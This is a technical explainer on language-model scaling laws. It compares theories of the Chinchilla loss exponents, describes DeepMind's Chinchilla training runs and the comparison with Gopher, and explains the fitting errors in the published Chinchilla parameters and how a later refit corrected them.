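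The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly they would change the model's weights, as a rough sign that the model used the same skill. Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The theory predicted −1.08, based on a model-size exponent of 0.083 that they had fitted without a constant term. The refit's α of 0.348 would imply a slope of −1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measurement, so the test does little to show which exponent is right.

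The predicted relation between the exponents underestimates β in the refit. With α = 0.348, it gives β = 0.258, but the refit found 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. The relation came closer on the published values, predicting β = 0.253 when the published value was 0.285. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

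Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss improved gradually over several model sizes. They can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

The quanta model also assumes that the subtasks in the data follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) tries to derive this power law from percolation, the study of how randomly connected points form clusters. Near a critical density of connections, cluster sizes follow a power law. If each cluster is a separate subtask, the subtasks have the distribution the quanta model requires. In this version, the network learns many subtasks gradually and in parallel.

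### Predicting the data exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, provide the strongest evidence that the text sets the exponents, because they predict the data exponent without fitting it to the scaling curve. They start from two properties of a text:

- The entropy of the next token falls toward its limit as the model sees more context. With n tokens of context, the excess is proportional to n^−γ.
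- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. At a distance of n tokens, its strength is proportional to n^−ρ (the paper writes β for this exponent, which here already means something else).

With D tokens of training text, random noise in the counts of token pairs is about D^(−1/2), and a model can only detect links between tokens that are stronger than this noise. The strength of these links falls with distance n as n^−ρ, so the furthest useful distance satisfies n^−ρ = D^(−1/2), which gives n = D^(1/(2ρ)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss above the floor is proportional to n^−γ, so the data exponent is γ/(2ρ).

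For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured γ = 0.325 and ρ = 0.88. With these values, ten times as much data makes the useful context 3.7 times as long, and the predicted data exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. They trained GPT-2-style models on both datasets and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates.

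Cagnetta and colleagues estimated one input, γ, from the losses of their best-trained models rather than from text counts alone, because measuring entropy at long contexts directly would take far too much data. Several kinds of model gave nearly the same value, which makes it more likely that γ is a property of the text.

The exponents 0.185 and 0.141 are at most about half of the refit's β, which is a bigger problem for the Chinchilla formula. The experiments only reached a useful context of a few tens of tokens, and the team leaves open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. They also chose conditions in which only the amount of data limited the model, whereas in a single-pass run more tokens also mean more training steps.

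### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues found that loss can follow power laws even when the training data contain none. They generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from node to node in a random network of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, which also contains no power law. When they trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node, the loss followed power laws with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted the results considerably worse.

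So the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. The same experiments weaken the case for a general limit of 1/2. For a task this simple, a program that just counts transitions would have an error proportional to 1/D, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.

The exponents did change with the data, however. The team trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text:

| Training text | Average model-size exponent | Average data exponent |
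|---|---|---|
| Generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The "words" in the first row are tokens. For real web text, the model-size exponent was also about 0.5. As the text became more complex, the model-size exponent halved, but the data exponent barely changed.

The model-size exponent also varied with the training method. On real text, it averaged about 0.35 with the standard method of scaling weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with an alternative called maximal update parameterization. The team calls this result preliminary, and other settings differed between the two sets of runs. If it holds up, α depends partly on the training method.

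Their reanalysis of the DeepMind runs also casts doubt on using a single β for all model sizes. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, β was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The separate curves had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error, though they were bound to fit better because they have many more free parameters. Still, the spread in β suggests that the formula's value is an average over model sizes.

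### The case for one third

Liu and Gore think data and architecture change only the coefficients. They argue for exponents of 1/3 by combining three results, one each for training time, width and depth.

The result for training time comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To put most of the probability on a few tokens, as real text usually requires, the scores must be far apart. Let s be their spread. While s is large but still well short of its target, the excess loss is proportional to 1/s, and the slope that pushes s upward is proportional to 1/s². This gives

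ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3), and excess loss ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In a single pass through the data, t is roughly proportional to D, which makes β about 1/3.

Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training, fits this well. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary, four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. But the derivation doesn't cover all of training. Late in the Pythia runs, the spread of the scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to changes in the direction of the weights, which they could not solve mathematically.

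The argument for width is geometric. A model represents concepts as vectors, and it has far more concepts than dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap, which is called superposition. When many vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found in a small artificial model that the loss also fell as 1/m for a wide range of concept frequencies. The exponent changed only when the frequencies were very uneven.

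With superposition suppressed, the model kept only the most frequent concepts, and the loss depended on their frequencies, much as in the quanta model. Both mechanisms can therefore occur in the same network. Which one matters for α depends on whether real language models are in superposition. In the paper's measurements, four families of open models had strong overlaps in their output layers and a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla family, N grows as m^2.52, so the refit's α converts to a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to 1, though about two standard errors below it.

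*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that the overlap measurements cover only the output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Two quantities can have the same exponent without one causing the other.

The third result is that the loss also falls in inverse proportion to depth, ℓ, because the layers do similar work and their errors average out. A transformer of width m has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3). Their contributions to the loss then both fall as N^(−1/3), which gives α = 1/3.

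The refit's exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are both within two standard errors of 1/3. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary for the Farseer models, they got 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data. They call these "broadly consistent" with 1/3, but the model-size exponent is more than three standard errors away.

If Liu and Gore are right, coefficients become much easier to compare. With both exponents at 1/3, the model-size coefficient is 374 for Chinchilla and 331 for Farseer, and the data coefficients are 1,076 and 918. Cubing the model-size coefficients gives N₀, which is 52 million parameters for Chinchilla and 36 million for Farseer. Some of that difference could still come from the text and the tokenizer. Liu and Gore also point to Muon, a newer optimiser that seems to speed up training by a constant factor but leave the exponent about the same.

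### What would separate the theories

Much of the existing evidence doesn't settle whether the exponents depend on the data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on web text alone and on code alone, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.50 and C^0.53, respectively. These similar growth rates don't show that α and β are similar for the two datasets, because the growth rate depends only on the ratio of β to α. Both exponents could be twice as large for code as for web text, and the best model size would still grow at the same rate.

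*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture, and that theory only partly explains why. Outside language, the architecture can matter too. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) cites an earlier study of particle jets in which six classifiers had data exponents from 0.037 to 0.105 on the same task.

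For language, Liu and Gore suggest that the theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the text, as Cagnetta and colleagues found. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent moves to 1/3. This would reconcile 0.185 with 0.366, but it doesn't explain why the model-size exponent fell by half in the experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues as the text became more realistic. The word-pair text was much less predictable than real text, with an estimated floor of 5.4 nats compared with 3.2, so models trained on it may never have made predictions peaked enough for the softmax argument to apply. But that argument concerns the data exponent, so it doesn't directly explain a change in the model-size exponent.

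The evidence that the exponents are close to 1/3 for models like Chinchilla is therefore much stronger than the evidence that changing the data can't change them.

Longer runs could test the proposed reconciliation. The fixed-exponent theory predicts that training on much more text of the kind Cagnetta and colleagues used would steepen the curve toward an exponent of 1/3. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts that the exponent would stay at γ/(2ρ) as long as the context window is long enough. Another test would be to train one architecture on several texts with different values of γ/(2ρ). The data exponents should differ between texts if the text sets them, whereas only B should differ if Liu and Gore are right. Both tests need fits with a constant term.

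For model size, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes changing the width or the feature frequencies and checking whether the measured overlaps predict the change in loss. The softmax explanation can be tested more directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that future models might avoid computing probabilities over the whole vocabulary at once, for example by choosing a group of tokens and then a token within it. If softmax causes the data exponent of 1/3, such a model should have a different exponent on the same text.

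## What the Chinchilla study did and established

Before 2022, labs that got more compute spent most of it on larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

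Before the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models*, reported that Gopher departed from the trend set by smaller models. On several benchmarks, the losses of models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay on a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, but Gopher's did not. The Gopher team suspected that either Gopher had trained on too little text or the trend was bending.

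Hoffmann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Gopher, then looked for the compute-optimal combination of N and D, meaning the one with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

### The training runs

The team trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens each. The abstract gives their sizes as 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, but the full list of 50 sizes starts at 44 million. Most sizes were above 500 million, whereas many of Kaplan's models were below 100 million. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. The collection contains about 2.35 trillion tokens, so even the longest of these runs used less than a quarter of it.

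The reported model sizes are slightly ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculated them from the listed widths and depths with a standard formula. The results differed from the reported sizes for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduced the reported sizes of 44 models. None of the five fitted values (E, A, B, α and β) changed significantly with the choice of parameter count.

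A more important design decision was how to schedule the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Labs usually lower it along a cosine curve during training, and much of the improvement in loss comes near the end, when the steps are small. If a lab plans a run of 130 billion tokens and measures the loss after 20 billion, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned for 20 billion tokens.

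Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule for all run lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind thought this had made short runs look worse than they were, and so had helped make large models look like the better use of compute. They therefore matched the schedule to the length of each run, lowering the learning rate tenfold by the end. They also tested schedules up to five times as long as the run, and found that loss got noticeably worse once the schedule exceeded the run by more than 25%.

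### Three ways to find the best model size

DeepMind estimated the compute-optimal sizes in three ways. All three assume that the best N grows as C^a and the best D as C^b, where a and b are the allocation exponents. Since compute C is about 6ND, a and b must add up to 1.

**The envelope of training curves.** The team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed each loss curve and plotted it against the compute used so far. At 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens used so far. Then they fitted power laws relating those sizes and token counts to compute. All the selected points came from the last 15% of a run, so the learning rate had nearly finished falling.

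**IsoFLOP curves.** The team chose nine compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving larger models fewer tokens. At each budget, the final losses form a valley when plotted against model size. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and those to the right were trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law through the nine best sizes.

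This method uses only final losses and needs no formula for how loss depends on N and D. Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have since adopted it. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the parabolas can misplace the optimum even when the data contain no noise.

In the third method, the team fitted E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of the runs from the other two methods. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Minimizing the formula for a fixed compute budget gives the best N and D for that budget.

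| Method | Model-size exponent, a | Data exponent, b |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 0.50 (0.501 to 0.512) |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 0.51 (0.483 to 0.529) |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 0.54 (0.542 to 0.543) |

The brackets show 80% intervals, which the team obtained by repeating each estimate on 100 random samples of the data. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data, fall far outside all of these intervals. A lab that gets 100 times as much compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the data if both exponents are 0.50, but 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data if Kaplan's exponents are right.

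The intervals for the parametric fit are suspiciously narrow, and the estimate of 0.46 falls outside its interval. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to the same early stopping of the optimiser that distorted the published values.

### Why Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters

For Gopher's training compute, which the team put at 5.76×10^23 FLOP, the fitted formula gave an optimum of about 40 billion parameters. This is much smaller than the 70 billion often attributed to the formula. The envelope method gave 67 billion, and the projections from the isoFLOP curves imply about 61 billion.

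The methods nearly agree for small models and drift apart as models grow. The table shows how many tokens each method recommends for a model of a given size:

| Parameters | Envelope | IsoFLOP curves | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
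| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first two of these columns. In the last column the ratio rises from 23 to 94.

The paper's projections contain a misprint. For 175 billion parameters, the paper lists the compute under the parametric fit as 1.26×10^24 FLOP, but with 12.0 trillion tokens, 6ND is 1.26×10^25. Rounding the exponents also changes the formula's results. For Gopher's compute budget, the unrounded exponents give the 40 billion parameters that the team reported, but the published values of 0.34 and 0.28 give 32 billion.

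Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters and chose the upper end, citing "dataset and computational efficiency considerations". At 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla needed 1.4 trillion training tokens. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion to use the same compute, slightly more than MassiveText contains.

Even if the published fit was right, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's compute would have a loss only 0.003 nats higher than the 40-billion-parameter optimum, because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. The refit puts the optimum at about 72 billion parameters, close to the size DeepMind built.

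### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla has 80 layers, the same as Gopher, but is half as wide (8,192 instead of 16,384). DeepMind planned to use the same compute for both, but by the 6ND rule Chinchilla used somewhat more. DeepMind's figures for Gopher's compute range from 5.76×10^23 to 6.3×10^23 FLOP, depending on the counting method.

Chinchilla did better on nearly everything the team measured:

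| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples given | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA, no examples given | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

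Chinchilla's MMLU score is 67.5% in the abstract but 67.6% in the results section. Both exceed the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year after the study. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied in two and lost in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It also lost to Gopher on four of the BIG-bench tasks.

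Chinchilla had fewer bits per byte than Gopher on all 19 subsets of the Pile. The improvement ranged from 2.7% on mathematics problems to 16.5% on old books from Project Gutenberg. The formula predicts a single loss for the whole training mix, so it can't explain this spread. It also doesn't cover differences between training sets. Jurassic-1 trained on much less text than Chinchilla but did better on mathematics problems and on chat logs from Ubuntu support channels.

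Because Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters, it also needs about a quarter of the compute per token to generate text, and much less memory. This benefit doesn't depend on which fit is right.

### How much of the gain came from size and data

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than N and D. Chinchilla was trained with AdamW instead of Adam, and it used a slightly different tokenizer and mix of training text. The tokenizer probably matters least, since 94% of its tokens are the same as Gopher's, though the team found that it helped with mathematics and chemistry.

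Numerical precision may matter more. Gopher's weights were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Scaling Language Models* reports that many weight updates were too small to register in this format, so many parameters stayed unchanged for many steps, which hurt performance. Chinchilla's training setup avoided the problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter model with Gopher's optimiser and precision and again with Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla's setup gave a clearly lower loss. So some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher probably comes from this setup rather than from its size or the amount of training text. Nobody has measured how much, because that would require retraining Gopher with the newer setup.

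Test questions or passages may also have leaked into the training text. Gopher was trained on about 28% of MassiveWeb, the largest source in its training mix, while Chinchilla was trained on all of it about 1.24 times. If a test passage was in MassiveWeb, Chinchilla was almost certainly trained on it and Gopher probably wasn't. The DeepMind team acknowledged this risk for the Pile and put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. But the Gopher paper says its filter for test material didn't cover MMLU or BIG-bench either, although BIG-bench was designed to be hard to scrape.

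The filter did cover WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, and Chinchilla did better than Gopher on both. Hoffmann and colleagues report a perplexity on WikiText-103 of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher. However, the Gopher paper lists 7.75 as the result on another dataset, Curation Corpus, and 8.12 as the result on WikiText-103, which would make Chinchilla's lead larger than reported. Leakage therefore can't fully explain Chinchilla's lead over Gopher, though it may have inflated some of the other scores.

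A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's law gives an optimal model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and DeepMind's envelope method gives 2.86 billion. The team trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. But this experiment's budget lies within the range of the isoFLOP runs, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation to budgets like Gopher's, which was about 190 times that of the largest isoFLOP run.

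### Which evidence supports which conclusion

The conclusion that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate rests mainly on the envelope and the isoFLOP curves. The published formula supported it least, because it favoured growing data faster than parameters. The similar exponents for web text alone and code alone also came from isoFLOP curves.

Later experiments elsewhere agree. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, began by imitating Kaplan's setup and got a model-size exponent of about 0.85, close to the 0.88 in Kaplan's data before a correction for batch size. They then changed one thing at a time:

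- Counting the compute of the model's final layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60.
- Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size and optimiser settings for each model size, with no decay at all, brought it to about 0.50.

DeepMind's result held up, but its explanation for the disagreement with Kaplan mostly didn't. A poorly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss but has little effect on how the best model size grows with compute. Porian and colleagues trained models of only up to 901 million parameters, yet when they extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, they predicted a size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

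In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models as small as Kaplan's, and left embeddings out of the parameter counts as Kaplan had. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Most of the conflict between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies can therefore arise even if the Chinchilla formula is right.

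How far the equal growth continues is less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve where their power laws would give a straight line. Fits to the first, middle and last third of the points on the envelope gave different projections, with the later points leading to smaller optimal models. They warned that they might be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets. They also had only two comparable large models, with none in between, and trained Chinchilla only once.

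The 70-billion-parameter model supports a simpler conclusion, that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. At that scale, a model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data did better, and on most tests the margin was too wide to be chance. But the comparison gives little information about exactly where the optimum is. According to the refit, any model with between about 16 and 280 billion parameters would have had a lower loss than Gopher if trained with the same compute. Chinchilla's better results were therefore compatible with an optimum of 40, 61 or 67 billion parameters, and DeepMind didn't train a 40-billion-parameter model for comparison.

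A model trained with more compute can beat a compute-optimal one, even if it uses that compute less efficiently. Soon after Chinchilla, Google released PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and trained on 768 billion tokens, using several times as much compute. It beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) wrote in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a summary on DeepMind's website, that their methods predicted such a result, but that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of PaLM's compute. The refit supports both points. It predicts a loss of 1.974 nats for Chinchilla, 1.951 for PaLM's configuration and 1.938 for the smaller alternative, assuming all three used DeepMind's text and training setup.

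The formula adds predictions like these to the study. The envelope and the isoFLOP curves, as DeepMind used them, give the best model size for each budget, but not the loss of a model that is deliberately too small or too large. The Chinchilla run did not test such predictions directly, because the paper doesn't compare the formula's predicted loss for Chinchilla with the model's actual loss.

The formula assumes that no text is repeated. This was nearly true of the runs used to fit it, but Chinchilla itself was trained on part of MassiveWeb twice and on Wikipedia 3.4 times. Wikipedia was only 1% of the training mix, so repeating it probably mattered little, but the study provides no evidence about heavier repetition.

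The published values of E, A, B, α and β have held up worst of the study's main results. The equation itself has held up better, because its recommendations agreed with those of the other two methods once Besiroglu and colleagues fitted it properly.

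## Fitting the five numbers to training runs

The errors in DeepMind's published values came from the curve fitting, the cheapest step of the study. The training runs were sound enough that another team got better values from them two years later without training any models. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 23 did not describe how they fitted their curves and only 19 came with analysis code.

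### Choosing and tuning the runs

The runs must vary N and D separately. Suppose a team trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/20^β)/N^β

Both terms now depend only on N, and they fall at nearly the same rate as N grows because α and β are nearly equal. For a billion-parameter model, the refit puts the model-size term at 0.357 nats and the data term at 0.356, but a fit to these runs could just as well put almost all of the combined 0.713 nats in the model-size term. That fit would predict almost no benefit from ten times as much text, whereas the refit predicts that the loss would drop by 0.20 nats.

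*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) calls one public dataset unsuitable for the Chinchilla formula because its runs keep to similar ratios of tokens to parameters and cover only 14% of the possible combinations of N and D. Another dataset in the paper covers 51 of the 54 combinations of six model sizes and nine token counts, which makes the N and D terms much easier to separate.

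The range of token-to-parameter ratios in the runs also affects the fit. When Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer fitted only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimal ratio for large budgets was below 18, and when they fitted only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A team that tests only the ratios it already believes are best is therefore likely to confirm that belief.

Each run also needs good training settings, because the formula has no term for a badly chosen learning rate. If poor tuning adds 0.02 nats to every run, most of the error ends up in E. But the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so using a single rate raises the loss more at some sizes than others and distorts α. In Li and colleagues' models, the best rate was 0.004 at 12 million parameters and 0.001 at a billion. Fixing one rate for all sizes greatly changed the fitted law. The fit with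 every model at 0.001 had the lowest fitting error of all the options they tried, so a close fit is not evidence that the runs were well tuned.

The usual remedy is to try several settings for each pair of N and D and keep the run with the lowest loss. DeepMind relied more on rules of thumb, and its peak learning rates ranged from 2×10^−4 for the smallest models to 1.25×10^−4 for the largest. Points from the middle of each run add data without more training, but the learning rate is still high at that stage. In *(Mis)Fitting*, adding these points made the fit more stable only some of the time.

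### Counting parameters

The next decision is which parameters to count in N. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compares three parameter counts for DeepMind's models. The counts differ by up to 15.2%, but the choice among them doesn't significantly change the fit. To find out what would change it, the paper also distorts the counts deliberately and refits the formula each time.

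Multiplying every count by a constant c changes only A, because

A/N^α = (A·c^α)/(cN)^α

Doubling every parameter count would multiply A by 2^0.3478, or about 1.27, and leave the predictions unchanged. This helps explain why the three counts agreed so well. DeepMind's reported sizes for all 50 models are higher than the standard formula gives, so much of the discrepancy is a factor common to all of them.

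Adding a constant to every parameter count is more harmful. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the count for a 42-million-parameter model but adds only 0.25% for a 16-billion-parameter model. On a logarithmic plot, the points for small models shift right while those for large models barely move, so the fitted line gets steeper. As the added constant went from −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481, A rose steeply, and E rose from 1.565 to 1.897. B and β showed no trend.

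Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count has a similar effect to subtracting a constant from it. With a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, DeepMind's smallest model has 16.5 million embedding parameters out of 44 million, or 37%. The largest has 165 million out of 16.2 billion, or 1%. A count without embeddings should therefore give a lower α, and Pearce and Song found 0.135 without embeddings and 0.366 with them.

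Either parameter count can work if the planner uses the same one for fitting and predicting. Mixing them causes errors for small models. Putting the smallest model's non-embedding count into the refit formula would overstate that model's loss by about 0.19 nats.

Random errors in the counts bias the fit less. They mainly widen the margins of error, although very large random errors leave A and α almost undetermined.

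### What the fit minimises

Once N, D and the final loss of every run are in a table, the fit looks for the five values that minimise

Σ Huber_δ(log L̂(Nᵢ, Dᵢ) − log Lᵢ)

Here L̂ is the formula's prediction, Lᵢ is the measured loss of run i, and the sum covers all the runs. The residual r is the difference between the two logarithms. It is roughly the relative error, so r = 0.01 means the prediction is about 1% too high. With logarithms, a 1% error has the same weight for a small model with a loss of 4 nats as for a large one with a loss of 2.3 nats.

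The Huber function turns each residual into a penalty:

- r²/2 if |r| is at most δ
- δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| is larger

The penalty therefore grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. A few of DeepMind's runs ended with losses up to 70% higher than those of similar runs, which corresponds to a residual of about 0.53. Under squared error, a run with that residual would count as much as 11,000 runs with residuals of 0.005. Under the Huber function with δ = 0.001, it counts as much as about 120 of them.

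Hoffmann and colleagues chose δ = 0.001 by trying alternatives. Larger values made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict larger, held-out runs poorly. Smaller values made no difference, probably because most residuals already exceeded δ.

The choice of δ also gave more weight to the runs that used more compute. DeepMind's runs below 10^21 FLOP had larger residuals than the others, so the Huber function treated many of them as outliers. This weighting is useful for predicting large models, but the larger residuals suggest that the formula describes the small runs less well.

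DeepMind's team did not search for E, A and B directly. They searched for the logarithms of these values and wrote the prediction as

log L̂ = log(e^(log E) + e^(log A − α log N) + e^(log B − β log D))

This is the log-sum-exp form. For the billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the three exponents are 0.597, −1.030 and −1.034, and their exponentials sum to 2.53, the same prediction as before.

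Writing E, A and B as exponentials keeps the search from producing a negative floor or a negative coefficient, because an exponential is always positive. Using logarithms also brings the unknowns to a similar scale. Raising B from 411 to 20,094, for example, increases log B by only 3.9.

### Starting points and error bars

The function to be minimised can have several local minima, so an optimiser that moves downhill from its starting point may not reach the lowest one. DeepMind used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the function's curvature from its recent steps, and ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points. The grid contained every combination of five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B. The team kept the best result and checked that its starting point was not at the edge of the grid, because a starting point there would have suggested that the grid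 was too small.

Czech and colleagues measured the benefit of these precautions on simulated runs with random noise, where they knew the true values. The worst error in an allocation exponent was 296% with a single random start and no log-sum-exp form, and 44% with a grid of starts and the log-sum-exp form. Mlodozeniec and Frei worry that fits of nearly equal quality can extrapolate differently, so they replace the grid with a branch-and-bound search that guarantees a nearly optimal fit.

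The last step is to estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. The analyst draws 240 runs at random, with replacement, from the original 240, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then fits the formula to this sample and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of each fitted value across these fits is its standard error.

Hoffmann and colleagues used 100 samples, each containing 80% of the data. If they drew these samples without replacement, the spread of the estimates across samples would be about half the true standard error.

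A bootstrap shows how much the five fitted numbers depend on which runs are in the dataset. It can't reveal an error that all the runs share, such as leaving embedding parameters out of the model sizes or using a learning rate that suits only the largest models.

### What went wrong in the published fit

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered DeepMind's data from a figure that shows each run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gives the model size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. The team converted the page to a vector graphic and read each dot's position and colour from the file. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. The model-size axis has labels but no tick marks, so the sizes are slightly uncertain too.

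This gave them 245 runs out of more than 400. They left out five with unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, then followed DeepMind's procedure on the remaining 240. The table gives standard errors in brackets, but DeepMind did not publish any for the five fitted values.

| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
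| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |

The published values have two separate faults. The simpler one is rounding. Comments in the paper's source files give β as 0.2849, but the paper prints 0.28. Lowering the exponent by 0.0049 multiplies the data term by D^0.0049, which is 1.13 at 100 billion tokens, so the printed value overstates the term by 13%, or about 0.04 nats. This error is larger than the 0.026-nat difference the refit predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. At this amount of data, each 0.001 of error in β changes the data term by about 2.5%, so exponents need at least four decimal places.

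The other fault was that DeepMind's team averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop before it reached the best values. Dividing a function by a constant doesn't move its lowest point, but it can shrink each improvement, and an optimiser stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold. With δ = 0.001, a run with a residual of 1% contributes a penalty of about 0.00001. Over 400 such runs the sum is about 0.004, while the average is still 0.00001, so even a substantial improvement in the fit can change the average by less than the threshold.

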